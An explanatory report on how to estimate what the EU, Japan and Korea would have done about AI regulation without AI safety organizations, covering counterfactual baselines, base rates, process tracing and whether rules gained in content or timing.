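# What the EU, Japan and Korea Would Have Done About AI Without AI Safety Organizations

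## What is a baseline, and why do claims of influence need one?

Between 2024 and 2025 the European Union, South Korea and Japan each adopted a general law on artificial intelligence. Groups that work on severe risks from advanced AI had campaigned for some of the resulting rules, and some of these groups now claim part of the credit. How much credit they deserve depends on what each government would have done without them, and a baseline is an estimate of that.

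The EU's AI Act shows the problem. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, its rules depended on how AI was used. Software that screens job applicants could face strict duties, for example, while a spam filter would not. The proposal had no separate rules for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, released its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August that year. According to Risto Uuk, who heads FLI's European policy work, FLI was one of several respondents who warned the Commission of the gap that month (*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, 2026). FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) then put general-purpose systems first.

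The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives every GPAI provider duties such as writing technical documentation and summarizing training content. Because the most capable models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks, their providers must also test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. In the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), its leaders call the Act a milestone "that we helped shape", and Uuk's biography credits him with a part in these provisions.

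An organization asked for a rule, lawmakers passed it, and the organization reported success, but that sequence doesn't show that the request caused the rule. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested treating GPAI separately in November 2021, three months after FLI's paper. FLI may have persuaded the Slovenes, or they may have noticed the gap when they read the draft or heard about it from another respondent. ChatGPT then came out in late 2022 and, by Uuk's own account, made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". Dates can only rule out a group's influence, as when its request arrives after the decision.

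Political scientists define influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. A match between the two is not enough to show influence, as *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) explains. If public opinion already favors what a group wants, the group looks stronger than it is. A group can also look weaker than it is, because one that seems to lose may have prevented something worse. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models (roughly, GPAI models) and the negotiations stalled, according to *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023) by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Even if the final duties had been much weaker than FLI wanted, FLI might still have had influence by helping to keep any duties in.

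A granted request is also weak evidence of a group's influence if similar groups often get what they want. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) recorded the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors on 70 legislative acts that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, and found that citizen groups were more successful overall than business.

Participants' own accounts of influence are of limited use. Associations have a reason to exaggerate their influence to members, as Dür notes, and sometimes a reason to play it down to avoid provoking a counter-lobby. Officials tend to say that nobody swayed them. FLI addressed its annual report to "Friends of FLI". The claim of influence in it could still be true, but it was made to supporters and without an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

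### What the baseline contains

Governments use the same idea when they assess their own policies. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2020), which reviews impact assessments for the British government, describes a counterfactual, or baseline, as the state of the world without the policy change. The estimated impact is the difference between the costs and benefits with the policy and those without it. This report compares the law with what it would have been without the work of the AI safety organizations.

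A baseline consists largely of regulatory momentum, meaning the laws, strategies, pledges and official work already under way that would have produced rules without the safety organizations. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025) makes a similar distinction when it separates the paperwork costs that a business would bear anyway from those that exist only because of a legal obligation. Most firms would keep accounts even if no law required it, so only the extra paperwork counts as a burden of the law. Likewise, whatever a government would have done anyway belongs in the baseline and doesn't count as the safety organizations' influence.

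The baseline for the AI Act is the law the same institutions would have passed, and when they would have passed it, if the safety organizations had been absent and everyone else had still been at work. Comparing the Act with no law at all is too generous, because everybody who wanted a law then looks successful. Researchers on lobbying would treat no law as the Act's reversion point, meaning the situation that holds if negotiators fail to agree. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) showed that assessments of interest groups' success differ according to whether they take a reversion point into account.

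Outside groups can then make two kinds of difference. A content effect is a change in what a rule says, and a timing effect is a change in when the same rule arrives. Suppose that without the safety organizations the Act would have passed in 2024 with no extra duties for models with systemic risk. If the EU would never have added those duties, the organizations had a content effect. If it would have added the same duties by amendment in 2027, they had a timing effect of three years. If instead the Parliament would have written the same duties in 2023 without them, the organizations had neither effect, even if they worked hard for the duties.

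A baseline also needs a starting date, and the Commission's draft of April 2021 may be too late to show what officials wanted before anyone lobbied them. *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), records that FLI had already commented on the white paper that preceded the draft and had published an open letter from European AI researchers. Influence at that stage leaves few traces in later amendments. The draft omitted general-purpose AI, which suggests that FLI had little influence on that point, but it may still have influenced the rest of the draft.

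No published study appears to estimate such a baseline for any of the three governments. The available evidence consists of a record of drafts and votes with their dates, participants' accounts of their own role, and what one can infer by comparing the two.

### Who counts as an AI safety organization

An AI safety organization is a non-profit or research group that works mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. FLI is one, since its stated mission is to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks". Companies and government bodies do not count, and neither do digital-rights groups such as AlgorithmWatch in Germany and Jinbonet in Korea, which work mainly on privacy, discrimination and surveillance.

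The boundary around AI safety organizations matters because the baseline removes everyone inside it and leaves everyone outside it still lobbying. Digital-rights groups and other critics of the industry also wanted the Act to cover GPAI. The AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with the social effects of AI, led a policy brief with researchers from the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and Yale. The brief argued that the Act must not exempt GPAI, and more than 50 institutions and individuals signed it. AlgorithmWatch (2023) also sent the negotiators a brief asking for clear and technology-neutral definitions of foundation models and GPAI. If the baseline removes only the safety organizations, these other groups still press for the rule, so the estimated effect is smaller. If it removes the other groups too, the estimate is larger, but it measures the effect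 of a coalition whose members wanted the rule for different reasons. The safety organizations also did not keep themselves separate from these groups. FLI lists an October 2022 joint civil society letter on general-purpose systems among its key documents.

Academics are harder to classify. FLI says it developed its position in close consultation with AI researchers and think tanks, and it names the Center for Human Compatible AI, a university research center. If such a center counts as a safety organization, the baseline excludes its advice. If it does not, its researchers could have taken the same advice to Brussels themselves, though perhaps with less effect without FLI's policy staff. Under the definition above, a center counts as a safety organization if it works mainly on severe risks, but a professor whom the Commission consults as an individual does not.

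Counting AI companies among the AI safety organizations would be worse than leaving them out, because it would group the firms that bear the duties with the groups that asked for them, and a single estimate of their influence would mix demands that partly cancel. Leaving the companies out still has a drawback. According to the Future of Life Institute's *About us*, FLI works closely with leading AI developers when it prepares its policy positions, so some of what it asked for may have begun as a company's idea.

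Some people move between outside organizations and regulators. The Institute for Law & AI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) includes a member's account of serving as a legal adviser on the GPAI Code of Practice to the European AI Office, which enforces the GPAI rules. Whether that was outside influence or the office hiring expertise, the baseline should include the lawyer the office would presumably have found instead. Only the difference between the two lawyers' advice counts as an effect.

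In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute credited the survival of the foundation model rules in the December 2023 deal on the EU AI Act to pushback from AI experts, academics, civil society organizations "and many others".

### How the three governments make law

In the EU, the Commission drafts a law. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position on the draft, and negotiators from all three then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. For the AI Act, the Council adopted its position in late 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the trilogues ended that December. The second EU instrument at issue is the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that GPAI providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. According to Uuk, nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting it.

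Japan's ministries do most of the drafting of bills, with advice from councils of outside experts, and the Cabinet submits the bills to the Diet, the parliament. For years the government relied on soft law, meaning guidelines and principles without legal penalties, such as its AI Business Operator Guidelines of 2024. In May 2025 the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* classes it as a "fundamental law", or framework act, which sets principles, bodies and plans and leaves much of the detail to later decrees or guidelines. The Act's only direct obligation on companies is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, and it has no penalties.

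In Korea, a bill goes to the National Assembly committee for its subject, then to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, then to a vote of the full Assembly. The ministry in charge, which for AI is the Ministry of Science and ICT, then prepares an enforcement decree with the details. Korea's AI law is also a framework act. The Assembly merged 19 bills into it and passed it on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and it took effect in January 2026. Although it is a framework act, it allows corrective orders and fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Because the decree comes after the statute, an outside group could affect whom the law binds even if it did not change the statute's text.

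### Two opposite errors

One error is to credit groups with what was coming anyway. A group that first called for a Korean AI law in 2023 would have seen one pass the next year, but legislators had introduced a first version in July 2020. Teles and Schmitt, writing about American campaigns in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, observe that many groups claim to be the decisive force behind any new law, though no success is the work of one organization. They compare the campaign for health care reform, which Congress passed in 2010, with the campaign for a cap on carbon emissions. The carbon campaign had money, business allies and a former vice president behind it, but its proposal never reached the Senate floor. They suggest that the difference may have been mostly luck. If so, an evaluator who looked only at the health care campaign would give its tactics too much credit.

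The opposite error is to treat whatever a government did as inevitable. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, called this "creeping determinism" and tested for it by giving people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. For some readers, the account ended with a sentence that presented one outcome as the true one. All readers then estimated how likely each outcome had been. In all 24 comparisons, readers who were told an outcome had happened rated it more likely than readers who were not, by about 11 percentage points on average. For example, those told that the British had won put the likelihood of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% among those told no outcome.

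Fischhoff's readers also changed their minds about which facts had mattered. Those who believed that the British had won gave much more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. The same bias can affect anyone who reconstructs how a law was made. Now that the AI Act exists, the Slovenian suggestion of November 2021 looks as if it led directly to the GPAI rules. That outcome looked far from certain in November 2023, when three large member states were opposed and the talks were deadlocked.

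It is less clear how far people can correct for this. Fischhoff found that they overestimated what they would have known without the outcome, even when he asked them to ignore it. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* later reported a more encouraging result. Participants who first judged an outcome in hindsight put it at 59% on average, but came down to 49% when then asked to judge it in foresight. So for the GPAI rules, it seems worth asking what an informed observer would have predicted in July 2021, before FLI's paper, and then accounting for ChatGPT, which OpenAI would almost certainly have released even if FLI had never written to Brussels.

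## How can one estimate what a government would have done?

Nobody can rerun the negotiations on the AI Act without FLI, so any baseline depends on an argument about something that did not happen. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) points out that political scientists make such arguments all the time, often without admitting it. Anyone who claims that A caused B in a single case also claims that B would have been less likely without A. A researcher can support this claim by finding real cases in which A was absent or by arguing about what would have happened in the same case without A. Since real cases are often too few, Fearon wanted researchers to describe the imagined case openly and defend it.

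Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who edited *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), proposed six standards for counterfactual arguments. First, an argument should specify what changes and which outcome is at stake. "The Act would have passed by the end of 2024 without a duty to report serious incidents" is specific enough to assess, unlike "AI policy would have been weaker." The argument should also have compatible steps, change known history as little as possible, and fit established theory and known statistics. Finally, it should imply something that one can check. For example, if Slovenian officials would have noticed the missing GPAI rules without FLI's help, their notes from before August 2021 might show that they already had.

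### Changing as little history as possible

The baseline for the AI Act follows the rule of changing as little history as possible. The safety organizations still exist, and the only change is that they do not write to, meet or publicly press the people making the law.

The main objection is that one can't remove an organization without changing other things. FLI existed because some researchers and donors worried about advanced AI. If they had still worried while FLI stayed silent, some of them would probably have written to Brussels themselves. If they hadn't worried, much more than FLI's behavior would have been different, perhaps including what officials and AI companies believed. Fearon used the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "cotenability" for the requirement that the imagined change be compatible with everything the argument holds fixed. Small changes can also have large consequences.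 In March 2023, while the Parliament was still working on its position, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Without the letter, the public debate that members followed would have been somewhat different.

The usual approach is to imagine a change close to the outcome. In a chapter of Tetlock and Belkin's book, Fearon argued that we can assess a counterfactual only if the supposed cause is near its effect in time and space. We can say something about an EU in which FLI stayed out of the AI Act from July 2021, but it is much harder to describe the EU if nobody had founded FLI in 2014, because seven years of other differences would have built up. Even with the later change, we don't know who would have taken FLI's place. One can make two estimates, one with no replacement and one in which sympathetic academics do part of FLI's work, and treat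 the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

### Projecting forward from official documents

The most direct way to build a baseline is to work out where a government was heading before safety organizations first contacted it. The researcher finds the date of that contact and collects the government's earlier strategies, consultation papers, work programs and speeches. The researcher then grades each document by how firm its commitments are, since a promise to propose a law by a certain month is stronger evidence than a hope that AI will respect human rights. The researcher uses these documents to estimate which law the government seemed likely to pass and when, adjusts for outside events that would have happened anyway, and compares the result with the real law.

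The EU's published plans are good evidence of what it would have done. A new Commission publishes political guidelines for its term, and every year, usually in October, it publishes a work program for the year ahead. In *Responsive Withdrawal?*, Reh, Bressanelli and Koop (2020) counted 151 proposals that the Commission announced in these programs between 2006 and 2018 that it would withdraw. The Commission failed to withdraw only eight of them, so its announcements of its own actions are fairly reliable.

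The Commission's announcements about laws are less reliable, because it needs others to agree before a law can pass. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* describes a directive on women on company boards that the Council blocked for ten years before it passed. Negotiators on a law coordinating social security systems reached provisional deals in March 2019 and December 2021, but the member states' ambassadors rejected both. Someone projecting from official documents would have expected both laws much too early.

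The main weakness of projection is that documents can't show how officials would have responded to something they did not foresee. A researcher who extended the Commission's draft of April 2021 would predict an AI Act without rules for general-purpose AI, and would then credit outside groups with all the rules of this kind in the final Act. But the Council and the Parliament might have added some of them on their own in response to ChatGPT.

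The wording of a proposal changes on its way to becoming law, even without a shock. *One agenda-setter or many?* (Rauh 2021) compared 2,237 Commission proposals with the adopted laws by measuring how much editing it took to turn one text into the other. It found that proposals from some Commission departments changed more than those from others. An estimate of what a law would have said should therefore allow for the usual amount of rewriting, and ideally for the record of the department that wrote the proposal.

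The cutoff date is also hard to choose, because public submissions have dates but a conversation at a conference may leave no record. An early cutoff makes it less likely that the documents already reflect the groups' ideas, but it leaves the researcher with older and vaguer documents, from which almost any later law could seem to follow.

### Base rates of legislation

A base rate is the share of similar bills that became law. To use one, a researcher picks a class of bills, counts how many passed and how long they took, and takes those figures as a first estimate before considering the specifics of the bill in question.

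The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. scRapEU's *General information*, a summary of public records downloaded by the scRapEU program, has the longest count for that procedure, covering 2,673 procedures up to June 2024. The European Parliament's report covers only the 2019 to 2024 term, when the Commission made 468 proposals and the EU adopted 415 laws. The ratio of these numbers, 89%, is not an adoption rate, because some of the 415 laws were proposed in the previous term and about 120 files were still open at the end.

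The Asia Business Daily counted 25,857 bills in the Korean National Assembly that sat from 2020 to 2024 (*21st National Assembly Bill Passage Rate Lowest at 11.4%*). It reported that 16,378 expired when that Assembly ended (*Concerns Over Repeated Political Conflicts in Female-Minority National Assembly*).

In Japan, the Diet has passed roughly 95% or more of the Cabinet's new bills in recent ordinary sessions. This figure is approximate and isn't compiled from many years of data. Most of these bills pass in the same session that the Cabinet submits them. The 2024 ordinary session lasted 150 days, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's *委員会別法律案審議結果* (2024), which lists what each committee did with its bills.

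| | Bills in the count | Became law | Did not become law | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2,673 procedures up to June 2024 (scRapEU) | 84.5%, or about 90% of those no longer pending | 8.8% withdrawn, 0.2% rejected, 6.5% still pending | 20 months on average in 2019–2024, or 24 without urgent files (European Parliament) |
| Japan | New Cabinet bills in recent ordinary sessions | Roughly 95% or more (approximation) | A few per session | Usually within one session of about five months |
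| Korea | 25,857 bills, 2020–2024 (Asia Business Daily) | 11.4% | About 63% expired with the Assembly; committees merged or dropped most of the rest | No average; a bill expires after at most four years |

An observer in July 2021 who knew nothing about the politics of AI could thus have given the EU's proposal about a 90% chance of becoming law in some form. If it had taken the average time, it would have been adopted in spring 2023. The Act took about 38 months from proposal to signature. Durations vary so much that the average doesn't predict a single law's timing well. Urgent files in that term took 1.7 months on average, while those that needed an early second reading took 39 months. The Parliament also lists the AI Act among the files on which more than four committees gave opinions, which probably slowed it down. An average of this kind therefore can't show whether a group sped up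 or delayed a law by six months.

The Korean figures need more care. The Asia Business Daily gave the 21st National Assembly's bill passage rate as 11.4% in one article and 36% in another, *21st National Assembly Bill Passage Rate at 36%, Worst Record*. The higher figure is close to the share of bills that did not expire, and it probably includes bills that a committee dropped after moving their contents into a substitute. For example, the Assembly merged 19 bills into the framework act on AI. A strict count would record all 19 as not passed, even though the Assembly did legislate on their subject.

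Many Korean bills are also duplicates or fragments of others, according to the Asia Business Daily's *The 21st National Assembly Proposes 26,000 Bills, the Highest Ever*. Bizhankook's *Bills Proposed by 22nd National Assembly Reach All-Time High* reports that members of the previous Assembly proposed 23,655 bills, about nine in ten of the total. The rate therefore mostly describes members' bills, not bills that a ministry wanted. A bill that expires can also come back. The AI bill was among those that expired when the Assembly ended in May 2024, which the newspaper editorial *How the legislature went off the rails* criticized at the time, but the next Assembly passed the framework act seven months later.

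The main weakness of base rates is that they cover only the bills somebody chose to introduce. Häge and Toshkov (2011), in *Anticipating Resistance*, noted that member states failed to adopt only about one Commission proposal in twenty. The Commission may be good at getting its way, or it may avoid proposing what it expects to lose. In their model, the Commission introduces a proposal only if the governments whose votes it needs would prefer the likely result to the existing law. If so, it should propose more when the Council is friendlier to European integration, and the number of directives it proposed between 1976 and 2003 broadly followed that pattern. Japan has a similar filter, since the governing party reviews Cabinet bills before they reach the Diet. A high pass rate is therefore useful for estimating what would have happened to a bill after its introduction, but it can't show whether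 officials would have written the bill.

The rate also changes with political conditions. Reh and colleagues found that the Commission was more likely to announce a withdrawal when Euroscepticism was high or when a proposal touched core state powers such as migration and finance. It was less likely to do so when the subject was prominent in member states, as AI was after ChatGPT, which would favor the AI Act. Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge (2017) argued in *The imperfect agenda-setter* that proposals fail more often when it is uncertain who will hold the deciding vote. AI proposals can also be withdrawn. In early 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which it had proposed in September 2022.

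A base rate for whole bills also can't predict whether a bill will include a particular clause. For the GPAI duties, one would need to know how often something like an amendment that adds a new category of product to a Commission proposal succeeds, and nobody seems to have counted. Base rates are therefore much better at showing that the EU would probably have passed some AI Act than at showing what would have been in it.

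### Comparison with similar governments

One can also estimate what a government would have done by looking at a similar one that had no safety organizations at work. If the two adopted similar rules, the organizations probably made little difference where they were active.

Synthetic control is a more formal version of this, which Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010) to estimate the effect of a tobacco law that California adopted in 1988. No single state was like California, so they built an imaginary one as a weighted average of others. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to one. The researchers chose them so that the average matched California's cigarette sales, and several things that predict sales, in the years before the law. They then followed both after 1988:

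estimated effect in a given year = California's sales − the weighted average of the other states' sales

By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person a year than people in the imaginary state. To see whether this could be chance, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 38 comparison states, as if that state had passed the law instead. They then measured how far each state departed from its own imaginary state after 1988, relative to how closely the two had matched before. By this measure, California had the largest departure of all 39 states. If the law had been assigned at random, the probability of that result would have been 1 in 39, or about 2.6%.

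With only a handful of governments, this test has almost no power. If only four others resemble the EU, even the most extreme result would occur by chance 1 time in 5. The method also needs an outcome that varies from year to year before the event, as cigarette sales do. Most governments had no general AI law before 2024, so their records are all zeros. Every set of weights fits those records equally well, so the data can't show which countries belong in the comparison. It is also hard to find governments that the safety organizations did not try to influence, and governments copy one another's laws.

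Governments can still be compared informally, but they differ in too many ways for two or three cases to show which difference mattered. The EU has stricter rules for AI than Japan and also had more active safety organizations. But its legal tradition and industry are different too, and its parliament often asks for stronger rules than the Commission proposed. Any of these could explain the stricter rules just as well as the safety organizations do. Comparison is more useful for ruling out claims that a factor was necessary. If one government adopted a rule without any pressure from safety organizations, such pressure is not necessary for a rule of that kind, although it may still have mattered elsewhere.

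### Process tracing

Process tracing examines a single case. A researcher lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it. For example, a researcher could use it to investigate whether the Slovenian suggestion of November 2021 came from FLI.

Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), sorted such evidence by what one learns from finding it or failing to find it. A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. If FLI's paper gave the Slovenes the idea, somebody on their side must have read it or heard about it before November. If nobody had, the explanation is wrong. Evidence that somebody had would only keep the explanation possible, since officials read many papers that do not change their minds. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation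 were true, such as an internal memo from October recommending a separate article because of FLI's paper. Finding that memo would nearly settle the question, but failing to find it would prove little, since officials rarely write such memos.

One can use Bayes' rule to estimate the odds that a group mattered. One starts with the odds before considering the evidence, then multiplies them by the probability of the evidence if the group mattered, divided by its probability if the group did not. The following example and its numbers are invented.

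Suppose that before looking at the evidence, a researcher puts the odds that a group mattered to a certain rule at 1 to 4, a chance of 20%. The researcher then finds that the rule matches the group's published position. The probability of a match is 0.9 if the group mattered and 0.6 if it did not, because many others wanted the same thing. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4 and the chance rises to about 27%. Suppose instead that the rule contains a distinctive clause that first appeared in the group's paper. The probability of this is 0.4 if the group mattered and 0.05 if it did not. The ratio is 8, so the odds become 8 to 4 and the chance rises to about 67%.

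| Evidence (invented example) | Probability if the group mattered | Probability if it did not | Chance it mattered if the evidence is there | Chance if the evidence is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule matches the group's position | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| The rule has a distinctive clause from the group's paper | 0.4 | 0.05 | 67% | 14% |

The match is roughly a hoop test, because its absence would weaken the hypothesis more than its presence would support it. The clause is closer to a smoking gun, meaning that its presence would be strong evidence for the hypothesis.

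Once the researcher has found the group's own clause in a rule, the rule's match with the group's position adds nothing, because a rule containing that clause would match anyway. Multiplying the two ratios, which would give 75%, would therefore count the same evidence twice. Real evidence often overlaps in this way. An annual report, an interview and a newspaper article may all repeat one person's account, and someone who counts them separately will become much too confident.

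The main weakness of process tracing is that the researcher has to judge these probabilities. If the group and the officials had both read the same academic article, the clause would be more likely to appear even without the group's influence. Raising that probability from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the final chance from 67% to 33%. The starting chance matters as much. If the probability stays at 0.05, the clause raises a starting chance of 5% to about 30%, and one of 50% to 89%. Base rates and earlier documents can help set the starting chance, which is one reason to use the methods together.

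Missing records also make estimates difficult. The Parliament counted 973 closed trilogue meetings between 2019 and 2024. It approved every request in that term for documents on its negotiations with the Council, so a researcher can recover successive drafts of a law. But there may be no record of what the negotiators said to each other or why one of them gave way. *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, a paper on how EU legislators reach compromises, notes that researchers do not know what share of legislative text comes from each institution. It will be even harder to work out how much comes from people outside the institutions.

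### Measuring influence across many laws

Dür's 2008 article on measuring influence compared three existing approaches: process tracing, asking participants who was influential, and preference attainment, which compares what a group wanted with what it got. Asking participants mostly measures reputation. Dür recommended combining the three because each has different faults.

Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) is a large application of preference attainment. She used a computer program to place 56 Commission proposals and the comments of more than 2,600 interest groups on a scale according to the words in them. She then checked whether the proposal each group commented on had moved toward that group's position after the consultation. She found that a group's success depended heavily on its coalition. Groups did better when their side as a whole was larger, supplied more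 information, and had more economic power or public support.

The main objection to preference attainment is that a law can match what a group wanted without the group having influenced it. Suppose a group wants a law at 8 on a scale from 0 (no GPAI rules) to 10 (the strictest rules), the draft is at 0 and the law ends up at 6. The law is now 2 points from the group's ideal instead of 8, which looks like a great success. But if ChatGPT alone would have moved the law to 6, the group had no influence.

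Over many laws, luck should partly even out, and researchers can also account for public opinion and other groups' positions. That works for a dataset like Klüver's, which is used to learn which kinds of groups tend to succeed. It helps much less with one law, where luck can't even out. For the same reason, *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) advised funders to judge an organization by its skill and record over a long period. For a single law, preference attainment is best used as a hoop test. A group that wanted something quite different from the final rule probably did not shape it, unless it prevented something it would have liked even less.

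Klüver's finding about coalitions also makes it harder to isolate the safety organizations, because a group may succeed largely thanks to its allies.

### When several causes were each sufficient

Suppose that FLI and the digital-rights groups each pressed for GPAI rules, and that either would have been enough. The rules would still have passed if only one of them had stayed silent, so a separate baseline for each would show that neither had any effect, although lawmakers might have left the rules out if both had stayed silent. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Courts have faced the same problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed. It seems wrong to let both fire-setters go free because the house would have burned anyway, and this is the main objection to defining causes by what would have happened without them.

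One reply is that whether a group was responsible for a result is a separate question from whether the result would have been different without it. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985 that something is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. By that test both fires are causes, and so are FLI and the digital-rights groups. But a donor who wants to know what the law would have looked like without FLI can still use the baseline, which correctly shows that the law would have been the same. A second baseline that removes both groups would show what they achieved together, but not each group's share.

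Describing the outcome in more detail also reduces the problem. Two groups may each have been enough to produce some GPAI rule, while only one of them was responsible for its wording or for its passing that year. And political causes rarely guarantee an outcome. If the rules had a 70% chance of passing with the digital-rights groups alone and a 95% chance with the safety organizations as well, the safety organizations added 25 percentage points. A yes-or-no baseline would miss that contribution, because the rules would probably have passed anyway.

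## How does changing a rule's content differ from changing its timing?

Suppose a researcher has built a baseline and concluded that the safety organizations made a difference. How much that difference was worth depends on whether they changed when the rule arrived or what it says:

value of a timing effect = years gained × yearly value of the rule

value of a content effect = change in the clause's probability × years the clause lasts × yearly value of the clause

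The second formula contains a probability because a group can usually only make a clause more likely.

In an invented example, a rule and a clause are each worth 1 unit a year. Bringing the rule forward by two years is worth 2 units. Raising the clause's chance of passing from 40% to 55% is worth 0.15 × 20 = 3 units if the clause lasts 20 years, but only 1.5 units if it lasts 10. Which effect is larger therefore depends on how long the clause lasts, and the two are equal at about 13 years. If the clause lasts only 10 years, its chance of passing would have to rise by 20 percentage points, rather than 15, to match the timing effect.

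Assuming that a clause is worth as much per year as a whole rule probably overstates the content effect, since a clause is only part of a rule and usually achieves less. If the clause were worth half a unit a year, it would have to last almost 27 years to match the timing effect. Some clauses are exceptions, such as one that gives a regulator the power to enforce the rest of the rule.

Both formulas count extra years, which makes them comparable. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives a more general version. It multiplies how long something lasts by the share of that time that depends on the event, and by the average value of the extra time. When the outcome is uncertain, it uses expected durations. In the example, the clause's expected duration rises from 0.40 × 20 = 8 years to 0.55 × 20 = 11 years. The share that depends on the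 group is therefore 3/11, and 11 × 3/11 × 1 gives the same 3 units.

MacAskill and colleagues also work through a case in which the value of each period is double that of the one before. This matters here because a timing effect always adds years at the start. If rules on advanced AI become more useful as models become more capable, those early years are the least valuable ones. If the next few years are the dangerous ones, they are the most valuable. Here is the example again with yearly values that start at 1 and then stay constant, grow or shrink:

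| Yearly value | Rule two years earlier | 15 points on a clause that lasts 10 years | 15 points on a clause that lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Grows 10% a year | 2.1 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| Shrinks 10% a year | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Charities that campaign for regulation already make estimates like these. LEEP, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, estimates that its lead paint programs in 13 countries avert the loss of a year of healthy life, or the equivalent in income, for $4.49, with a 90% interval of $0.78 to $12.93. LEEP cautions that the model is mostly predictive, partly because nobody yet knows when enforcement will begin in most of the countries. Any such estimate also depends on when regulation would have come without the campaign. For Malawi, LEEP assumed that regulation would take one year with its campaign and nine years without it, and it called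 the nine years a guess. If the true figure were five years, the campaign would have brought regulation forward by four years instead of eight, roughly halving the benefit.

### How long policies last

The most direct evidence on how long policies last comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He tracked more than 800 policies on which American states had held close referendums since 1900. Because policies that passed were more popular to begin with than those that failed, he used a regression discontinuity design, looking only at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Whether a measure gets 49.8% or 50.2% is close to chance, so later differences between measures that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed should come from the result of the vote.

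Narrowly passing, rather than narrowly failing, raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed in the first years or decades after their defeat, but after that the gap mostly stopped narrowing.

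This gap is the right input for the model because it accounts both for measures that passed but were later repealed by legislators and for measures that failed but passed later. If the gap never fell below about 40 points during the century, passing added at least 40 years in force on average. By that measure, a 15-point gain would be worth at least 6 units in the example, three times as much as the timing effect. Freitas-Groff's own estimate is higher, probably at least 100 extra years, but it extrapolates beyond the period he observed. He contrasts it with charity evaluators' usual assumption that a successful campaign brings a policy forward by about five years.

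The results of local referendums look less permanent. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applies the same design to American towns that voted between 1988 and 2012 on whether to pay for preserving open land. Towns that narrowly rejected their first proposal later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than towns that narrowly accepted theirs. Second attempts succeeded about half the time, so for some towns the first vote affected only the timing.

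The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because in both, advocates reversed some narrow defeats but far from all of them. Towns that narrowly rejected their first referendum started one success behind towns that narrowly passed it, and later made up 0.28 of that on average. That leaves a gap of 0.72, although a later referendum may have paid for different land.

Ordinary legislation also changes more than people often assume. William Howell and Christopher Berry examined all 2,059 federal programs that the United States set up between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, especially when control of Congress changed hands, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that this research found that in each of its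 first ten years, a program has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, and about a 1% chance of being terminated outright. Programs that survive the first decade are much more likely to continue unaltered.

At 4.5% a year, about 37% of programs would end or change within ten years. If that rate continued, the average program would last about 22 years unchanged, longer than the 13 years the clause needs to last in the example. The clause would last less than 13 years on average if its yearly chance of removal were above about 7.5%.

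A clause can also disappear while the rest of its law survives. Patashnik gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, the American health care law of 2010. Congress later repealed its tax on expensive health plans and its advisory board on payments, which the economists involved had both considered important for controlling costs. The rates for whole programs may therefore overstate a single clause's chance of surviving.

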